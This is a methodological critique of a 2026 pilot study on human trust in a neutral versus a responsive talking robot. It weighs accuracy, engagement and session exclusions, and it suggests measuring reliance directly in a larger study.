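A pilot study from March 2026 shows how much the interpretation depends on which behaviour researchers measure. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had 29 people solve puzzles with a small talking robot. Participants first had to ask the robot yes-or-no questions to identify a suspect among 24 pictures. They then searched computer logs to find a missing robot's location, and could ask for help with this task but did not need to. One version of the robot offered encouragement and guidance when people seemed to struggle, while the neutral version mostly waited for questions.

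The main analysis leaves out five sessions in which speech recognition failed in more than 60% of exchanges.

| | Neutral robot (10 people) | Responsive robot (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, questionnaire on industrial robots (0 to 100) | 39 | 67 |
| Trust Perception Scale (0 to 100) | 59 | 77 |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 66% |
| Identified the suspect | 3 (30%) | 9 (64%) |
| Identified the zone of the building | 5 (50%) | 4 (29%) |
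| Engaged responses that the robot detected | 2.0 | 3.5 |

If overall accuracy is the primary behaviour, the result is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +25 percentage points, so the data don't establish that only the rating changed. Overall accuracy also combines tasks on which the differences went in opposite directions. People with the responsive robot did better at identifying the suspect, which required the robot's help, and worse at identifying the zone, which did not. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the pattern may be due to chance, but overall accuracy would hide it if it were real.

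If engagement is the primary behaviour, both measures changed as expected. People with the responsive robot gave more engaged responses and rated their trust higher. However, the robot classified which responses were engaged, and people may simply have replied warmly because it praised their questions. Neither accuracy nor engagement measures reliance. Kohn and colleagues accept team performance as a stand-in for trust only under strict conditions, such as when the machine is always right.

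Heron and Lau conclude that trust depended more on the quality of the interaction than on success at the task. That may be right, but the accuracy results are too uncertain to rule out an effect of success. The responsive robot also gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral one, so participants may have trusted it more for its usefulness as well as its friendliness.

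The trust result depends partly on excluding some sessions. With all 29 people included, the estimated effect on the industrial-robot questionnaire falls from 15 points to 7, with a 95% credible interval from −2 to 17. Heron and Lau acknowledge that the robot's style may have affected which conversations broke down. If so, excluding those conversations could exaggerate the style's effect on trust.

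A larger study could use the optional task to measure reliance directly, by counting how often people ask the robot for help and how often they follow its suggestions. The researchers would also need to record whether each suggestion was good, because the robot did not have the answer to this task and following its suggestions could be a mistake.
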